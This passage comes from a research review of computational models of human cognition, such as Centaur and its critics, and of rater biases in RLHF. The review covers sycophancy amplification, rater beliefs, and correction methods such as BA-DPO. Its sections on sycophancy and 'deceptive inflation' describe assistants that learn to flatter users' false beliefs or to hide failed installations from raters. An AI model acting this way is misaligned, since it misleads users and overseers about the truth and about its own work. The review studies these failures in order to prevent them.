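| Three options, after training on similar games with two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The second and third tests are fairly close to its training data. The second replaced spaceships with magic carpets in the cover story. The third used a game with three options, and Psych-101 had no such games but did have some with more than three. The cognitive model in the third test used parameters fitted to the two-option game and did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Logical reasoning is a harder test of generalisation, and Centaur's proportional improvement over Llama was larger there than in the other three tests.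 Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play on its own, feeding its responses back in as if they were a participant's. This is a stricter test than predicting one response at a time, because without a real person's previous responses to correct it, a model can drift further from human behaviour. In a two-option exploration game, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, it reproduced the range of human learning strategies, not just the average one.

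### Does it use the task?

A model can predict choices well by relying on shortcuts. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, and a model can learn this pattern without any information about what the key does. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2026), Liu and Ding tested for such shortcuts in the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the participant's choices.

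Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or false. When given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions. An earlier paper, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had raised the same concern.

The false instruction is weak evidence for this. The rest of the transcript still showed a participant who wasn't pressing J every time, and a model trained to predict that participant should go by the record. The choices-only result is stronger evidence, since the cognitive models had the full task. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that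 Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof", though they had tested only four tasks. Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science before it published.

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, published a broader test. They fine-tuned smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

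retention = (chance score − score with parts removed) / (chance score − score with the full text)

Retention was 84% without the instructions. It fell to −12% when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", and to −26% when they kept only the choices and a minimal list of the possible responses. Guessing between two options scores 0.69, where lower is better. A model that scores 0.44 with the full text would therefore score about 0.48 without the instructions and 0.72 with the vague phrases.

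This is strong evidence against the idea that past choices are enough, though the negative figures probably overstate it. A model that merely lacked information should do about as well as guessing, so a model that does worse is making confident wrong predictions, perhaps because it wasn't trained on transcripts like these. In a second test, which doesn't have this weakness, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the predictions in a task with unrelated trials but did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

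### Behaviour without cognition

Even a model that uses the task may not work as people do. Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". Their main reason is that a theory of the mind rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, for example, but Centaur could learn to predict data with that pattern as readily as real data. O'Grady (2025) reports similar complaints from cognitive scientists, who pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and give superhuman reaction times.

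Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a model can fit human behaviour well without being a model of the mind. They gave other language models information about the structure of one well-known learning task, without training them on the task, and some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did.

Centaur's developers describe it as a step towards a theory rather than a theory. The closest they have come to answering their critics is a larger test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). They collected Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and found that Centaur predicted behaviour in tasks outside its training data better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This answers the charge that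 Centaur only memorised its training tasks, but not Orr and colleagues' objection to treating prediction as explanation, however good the prediction is.

### Smaller and broader models

Most of Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments doesn't depend on its size. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and one with 0.6 billion matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in those experiments. On unfamiliar experiments, the larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen beat a 14-billion-parameter language model that had never been fine-tuned on human behaviour.

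Oh and Gobet therefore recommend using these models to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score any theory could reach given how randomly people behave, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. An assistant would have to predict what people would do in situations that no experimenter has set up, where fine-tuning helped least reliably.

Other groups have trained models on a wider range of data. According to Oh and Gobet's review, Be.FM was trained on the behavioural science literature, Socrates on large social surveys that include respondents' demographic details, and HumanLLM on social media. Adding more participants to the same experiments would help little, since each doubling of Psych-101 brought a smaller improvement than the last. Nobody has yet measured how much adding new kinds of experiment would help.

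### Where a bias sits in a predictive model

Centaur has no separate reward function, transition model or planner. It produces a single set of probabilities:

P(next response | instructions, what the person has seen, their earlier responses)

A false belief, an unusual taste and a mental shortcut can each raise the probability of the same response. A model trained on insurance records might predict an 80% chance that the homeowner from the earlier example will renew, but that forecast doesn't show whether the homeowner overestimates the risk of a flood or has a lot to lose.

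It would be a mistake to treat a predicted choice as what the person wants. Scoring each action by how likely the person is to take it would rest on the absurd assumption that people want whatever they do. More accurate predictions wouldn't fix this. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the version with the most accurate predictions of actions inferred rewards that were almost worthless.

Peterson and colleagues' mixture model has a utility curve and a probability weighting curve, but the researchers decided in advance to count any distortion of the payoffs as utility. The fitted utility curve will therefore look the same whether people avoid losses because losses hurt them more than equal gains please them or because, as Oprea suspects, they miscalculate.

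The mixture also has a special rule for problems in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. It predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble anyway. This is the closest any of these models comes to marking a choice as an error, but the rule predicts only how many people will make that choice. Calling the choice an error requires assuming that people prefer more money, a largely uncontroversial example of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

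A predictive model might still help identify what kind of error somebody is making. A designer could add a sentence to the homeowner's description saying that the true chance of a flood is 1%, and see whether the forecast changes. If the predicted chance of renewal fell from 80% to 30%, a false belief would be the more likely explanation. This is the information test from earlier in the report, applied to a model instead of the person. It works only if the model correctly predicts how people respond to information, which is hard to learn from records of people who never received any. The designer would have to check at least some of the forecasts against the choices of real homeowners who were given the information.

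### Recovering readable theories

Researchers have also used predictive models to find theories that people can understand. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment where participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product favourably. They asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

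This strategy, written as a formula, fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a scale that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer favourable ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.

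They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. For example, if the best expert likes only product A and the next two like only product B, counting the experts who like each product favours B by 2 to 1. If each expert instead has half the weight of the one above, A wins by 1 to 0.75. Someone who gives the second method 90% of the weight scores A at 1 and B at 0.875, and so chooses A. The strict rule could never predict that choice. The revised formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

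*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) took the same approach, starting with a search over formulas on the choices13k problems that state all the probabilities. The search found a version of prospect theory that predicted the majority's choice 82.4% of the time, about as well as Peterson and colleagues' network with the same theory built in.

In 2025, Rmus and colleagues introduced GeCCo, which uses a language model to write cognitive models as computer code, with parameters that researchers can fit to each person. The language model works from material in its prompt, without fine-tuning. According to Oh and Gobet, the resulting programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models that researchers wrote themselves.

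Code has labelled variables, which an observer lacked in the example of Alice's poker game. But here a language model chose the labels to fit behaviour that other programs could also fit. In the product experiment, someone who relies heavily on the best expert may believe that the others are unreliable or may just be saving effort, and the formula is the same in both cases. A readable theory still makes it much easier to see what to ask the person next, and Centaur alone doesn't provide one.

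### Language models as stand-ins for people

Asking an ordinary chatbot to play a participant is even cheaper because it requires no behavioural data, but Binz and colleagues' 2026 study suggests that chatbots are the wrong language models for this. The study compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had undergone *post-training*, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

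These effects are small but growing. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the loss rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Reasoning tasks were among the worst affected. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They cite earlier studies in which human-like biases faded in newer models, which behaved more rationally. Training that makes an assistant better at a task may therefore also make it worse at predicting its user's mistakes.

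Giving the model details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, hardly changed the accuracy of individual predictions, which shifted by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

Language models used as stand-ins for people can be less loss-averse than people are. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine post-trained models choose between sure amounts and even gambles. Their estimates of loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, while the usual figures for people are 2.25 and, in a recent meta-analysis, 1.96. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average than the sure amount. A model with a λ of 0.88 would accept an even gamble to win 110 or lose 100, which a person with either of the usual figures would refuse.

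The models' reported feelings were further from the human pattern than their choices were. Most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses when asked how each outcome would feel, one at a time, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, the difference disappeared in one and reversed slightly in the other. However, Marks and Vollberg asked the models to answer for themselves, and a model that isn't loss averse might still correctly predict that a customer would be.

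Language models also differ widely from one another. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for seven models at values from 0.01 to 4.0, compared with 2.63 for people in the experiment they adapted. Prospect theory described two of the seven models so poorly that their λ values mean very little. A developer who wanted to make a stand-in's choices look more human would need a separate correction for each model and would have to remeasure it after every update.

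## Biases in the ratings that train language models

Training a language model to give correct answers may remove some of the human biases it learned from text, but training it on people's ratings can add others. Developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, and the standard formula can represent a consistent bias in those choices only as reward.

Suppose a user says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters compare answers that agree with answers that correct the mistake. If they pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 gives agreeing answers a reward one unit higher. The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best compromise is

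new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(t × reward)

where t sets how strongly training pursues the reward. If the model originally agreed 30% of the time, it agrees 54% of the time at t = 1 and 90% at t = 3. At the higher setting, the model favours agreement more than the raters did.

### When training amplifies agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased ratings increase it. For a prompt x that contains a false belief, they define a bias statistic, which under the Bradley–Terry model is

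B(x) = average of log [ P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁) ]

Here y₁ is an answer that agrees with the user, y₀ is one that doesn't, and the average covers all such pairs the original model might produce. B is the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction. It is 0 if raters are indifferent and 1 in the Great Wall example. B can be positive for users on both sides of the same question, so it doesn't measure a political leaning.

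If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. Weak training then makes the model agree more often. If the Bradley–Terry model fits only roughly, B has to exceed a margin that grows as the fit worsens.

B can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer more often than not. For example, if raters prefer it 60% of the time over nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, which is unusually good, the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth. Their average, B, is about −0.09, so weak training reduces agreement.

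The result of strong training depends more on the highest rewards than on the average. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 0, while 1% of agreeing answers receive 5 and the rest receive −0.1. Agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward, so training at strength t = 0.1 makes them a little rarer. At t = 1 they become more common, because the few answers with a reward of 5 become 148 times as likely before rescaling.

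Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions with known answers. They added either a user's wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge to a first answer to each question. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

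This supports their account of what happens when a model is trained on a biased reward, but it is weaker evidence about where the bias came from. They didn't measure bias in the people whose ratings trained these reward models, and a reward model might also favour a false answer because it fails to detect the error.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. In the Great Wall example, a penalty of 1 returns the model to its original rate of agreeing 30% of the time, but doesn't lower it further. Applying the penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at their beliefs.

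### The mistaken rater and the rater who likes agreement

A positive B can come from a rater who also believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. This rater wants a true answer but picks a false one, which is an error of belief. A positive B can also come from a rater who knows the claim is false but prefers the answer that feels more supportive. This is an error of evaluation if the rater would reject the choice on reflection; otherwise, it may be a real preference for tact. Shapira and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

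The distinction matters when developers choose raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as when chatbot users click a thumbs-up button. Suppose people who share a misconception pick the answer that agrees with it 90% of the time, and everyone else picks that answer 20% of the time. If the users who hold the misconception rate the answers, B is 2.2. If independent raters do so and a fifth of them share the misconception, they pick the agreeing answer 34% of the time overall, and B is about −0.7.

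A fall like this wouldn't prove that false beliefs were the cause, since independent raters also don't get the pleasure of being agreed with. Telling raters the correct answer before they choose would be a better test. Raters who were mistaken should switch to the response that corrects them, while raters who already knew the answer but like supportive responses should choose as before.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

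Raters may also be wrong about the system they are rating. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rater comparing two clips of a self-driving car, one in which it takes a short road along a cliff and one in which it takes a long detour. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly but worse if it might slip, so the rater's choice depends on how well they expect the car to drive after training.

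In their model, the probability of preferring a clip is proportional to

exp(α Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)), where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The *advantage* A is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The sum covers the actions in the clip, γ is the discount factor and α works like the rationality parameter. Q and V are both calculated for an agent that goes on to behave as the rater expects, whereas an earlier version of the model used an agent that goes on to behave perfectly.

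Suppose the cliff road leads to a junction where the car gains 1 by turning the correct way and loses 1 otherwise, while the detour is worth 0. A rater who expects the car to turn correctly 90% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it to the detour. If the trained car turns correctly only 40% of the time, it loses 0.2 on average by following that preference.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a small grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and the simulated rater could assume the wrong fraction. The table gives the average return after training.

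| Random moves the rater assumes | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the rater assumed perfect control.

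An experiment then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

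The crash video also made participants' comments about the car's abilities more negative, which fits the theory. But watching a crash might make anyone more cautious about driving in general. Showing a crash that involved an unrelated car would help separate the two explanations.

If raters' beliefs cause the bias, developers can correct those beliefs by showing raters how the current system behaves, without adjusting the ratings. Dandekar and colleagues add that the examples must be representative. A developer who left out the system's failures could steer the ratings this way.

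### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about what the system has already done, especially when an AI agent does much of its work in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that might have produced it. The rater then judges the observation by

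apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is how good those events really are for the rater. Standard RLHF treats this apparent value as the value of what actually happened.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6 and not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The rater therefore values a log with no error message at −0.6 on average and prefers it to one with a visible error, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two-thirds.

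Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that a system earns better ratings by making raters overestimate it more. Suspicious raters can instead cause *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, a rater who suspects that silence means nothing happened will favour an assistant that prints a long log, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to raters but isn't, and the truly best policy looks worse to them, the first policy must show at least one of these faults, provided that the same events always produce the same observation.

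Developers who knew what raters believed could account for those beliefs in training. In four toy cases with a simulated rater, standard training never found the best policy, while training that included the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because what the rater wanted couldn't be determined from the ratings. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, only their average value can be inferred from the ratings. An average of 5 could mean that both are worth 5, or that a success is worth 100 with the messages switched off and −90 with them left on.

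People don't really assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's belief as a list of features the rater thinks are present. In a 2017 experiment the paper cites, raters watching a video thought a simulated robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers know that a rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they can count the good rating in favour of holding it. The method can recover what raters want if the things they believe they saw are varied enough, but so far it is only a theory. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large AI models could stand in for the features in a rater's belief.

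### Tired raters and missing preferences

Some bad ratings are random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of model as Christiano and colleagues, in which raters sometimes pick at random, perhaps because they are exhausted. Random picks make a majority smaller but can't reverse it.

Tiredness may not always produce random picks, though. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that, when three people labelled the sentiment of texts, their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, most clearly for two of the three. A tired person who keeps repeating one label adds a bias towards that label. Three people are too few to show how common this is, and they weren't comparing chatbot answers.

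Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stress could shift many raters in the same direction. If distressing work raised every rater's log-odds of choosing a comforting answer by 0.5, an even split would become 62% to 38% in favor of that answer, and adding more raters under the same conditions wouldn't change that. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who rank chatbot answers.

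A rater may also have no preference for a bias to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice with scores at least 15 points apart, they classed 25 as answers with no real opinion behind them and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. These shares don't show how common such answers are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also relies partly on their judgement of which exchanges anyone could have an opinion about.

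In a second dataset, wording affected how harmful people rated various requests. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency skews ratings rather than adding neutral noise, because inconsistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Some of that gap could come from random answers. A rater who picks numbers at random from 0 to 100 averages 50, which would look lenient if careful raters averaged 70. It is also unclear whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

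Survey researchers have dealt with biases in ratings for decades. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that ratings reflect the interface as well as the rater's preferences, and that changing the interface can lead people to follow a different preference model. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, find that current practice falls short of survey standards, for instance in defining whose views the raters represent. They also point out that developers tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer. A bias shared by all the raters may therefore come from the instructions.

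Repeating questions and varying their wording would catch many unstable answers. But a rater who always prefers responses that agree with them, or who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", would pass both checks.

### Lowering β for suspect ratings

Horter and colleagues try to catch stable biases by having a language model judge each rating. Where earlier work fitted a single β to all of a person's choices, they give each comparison its own:

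β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the rating, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around that threshold. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a rating with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. The method therefore comes close to deleting ratings with a D well above θ.

The judge considers both the question and the answer the rater chose. If a rater avoids the conjunction fallacy on a question that usually provokes it, the rating is useful and the method keeps it. In a small test, a version that scored only how likely the question was to provoke a bias did no better than standard training.

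The main experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases, each reduced to one biased and one unbiased option. The researchers simulated human raters by marking the biased option as preferred three times as often as the unbiased one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Unbiased answers |
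|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with β set by the judge | 67.6% |

The middle row also shows amplification. A quarter of the labels favoured the unbiased option, but the trained model almost never chose it. Other fixed values of β did about as badly, as expected, because changing β doesn't change which option the labels favour. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, the judge's version still reached 53.5%.

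These gains depended on how accurately the judge identified the biased option. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for them.

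The experiment's results may depend more on the judge than on the ratings. Every pair has one biased and one unbiased option, and the method discards nearly every rating that favors the option the judge considers biased, so the remaining ratings mostly reflect the judge's opinion. In real comparisons, chatbot answers usually differ in many ways at once, so a rating could still carry information that the judge lacks. Testing that would require real raters and independent evidence of what they wanted.

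### A bias term for each rater

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate the bias from the ratings themselves. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, using an implied reward like the one in KTO. KTO builds an assumed human bias into training, whereas BA-DPO tries to keep the raters' bias out of the model. The developer first names an attribute that shouldn't affect the ratings, such as length. Then

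P(rater k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θₖ[δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)] )

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model, δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if not, and θₖ is rater k's bias towards it. Training fits the biases and the language model together, and developers then use the language model without the bias terms.

Suppose three raters compare long and short answers that are otherwise equally good, and their log-odds of choosing the long one are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Length may have no real value, in which case these numbers are the raters' biases, or it may have a real value of 1, in which case their biases are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both explanations predict every vote equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine the differences between raters' biases but not the bias they all share, if enough raters have judged the same comparisons. The shared bias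 is what matters for the trained model, because its training data don't identify who cast each vote.

Something other than the votes therefore has to determine how much bias the raters share. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was before this training, which in effect treats all of the raters' shared liking for it as bias. Developers can instead choose a target, such as equal numbers of answers with and without the attribute. Ferrara and colleagues also propose estimating the shared bias from a few raters known to be unbiased, but they haven't tried this, and someone would have to establish that those raters were unbiased.

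BA-DPO was tested on simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain names. The original model used the different groups of names about equally often. After ordinary DPO, it used a favoured kind of name with a probability between 0.96 and 0.99. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift, and its estimates of individual raters' biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98. When the developer identified only one of two biased attributes, the other bias stayed in the model.

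With real raters, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The researchers used 30,847 judgements by 227 people who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO made the smaller of two language models write 96 more tokens per answer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, so it is hard to say whether BA-DPO removed too little of the increase or too much.

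A developer could also use BA-DPO against sycophancy by naming agreement with a false belief as the attribute. The votes still wouldn't show how much of the raters' shared liking for agreement is bias. But facts about the Great Wall would give the developer a reason to set a low target, whereas no comparable fact determines how long an answer should be.

### Is it paternalistic to correct ratings?

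Both methods can train a model to give answers that most raters rejected. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret ratings only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model trained on biased ratings would pass the biases on to users, who may accept its answers without much question.

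The reply works fairly well for errors of belief. A rater who commits the conjunction fallacy was trying to pick the more probable statement, so correcting the choice serves the rater's aim. But the experiments show only that people often make this mistake, and a judge must still decide whether this rater made it. In the main experiment, the judge identified the more biased option in 82% of pairs. Developers could avoid some of the judge's errors by showing raters the relevant fact and letting them choose again, at least for the ratings the judge flags.

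The reply is circular when applied to errors of evaluation. Experiments can show that people give extra weight to losses or to money already spent, but not that they would consider this a mistake. The smaller of Horter and colleagues' two datasets treats the sunk cost fallacy as an error with a correct answer, though some people would, on reflection, defend choices influenced by past spending. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, when people saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed those choices less than half the time.

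The point about users is stronger here because a rater's tastes don't bind everyone who later uses the model. But that point doesn't show that the judge's standard is right for users either, and developers could ask the users.

How much weight a rating should get also depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority. If raters only extend the developer's own judgement, the developer can correct them. If their ratings are evidence, the developer can discount unreliable ones. But if raters have authority to decide how the model should behave, perhaps as representatives of the public, the developer needs a better reason to discount their ratings than that the ratings seem irrational.

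Developers could ask a rater who likes agreement, before the rating starts, whether they want an assistant that tells them when they are wrong. If the rater says yes and then rewards flattery, discounting those ratings follows the rater's stated wish, much as enforcing a screen-time limit follows the wish of the person who set it. If the rater says no, a developer may still decide that the model shouldn't confirm false beliefs, because other people rely on its answers too. The developer would then be overruling the rater's preference and would have to justify that by the effect on those other people.
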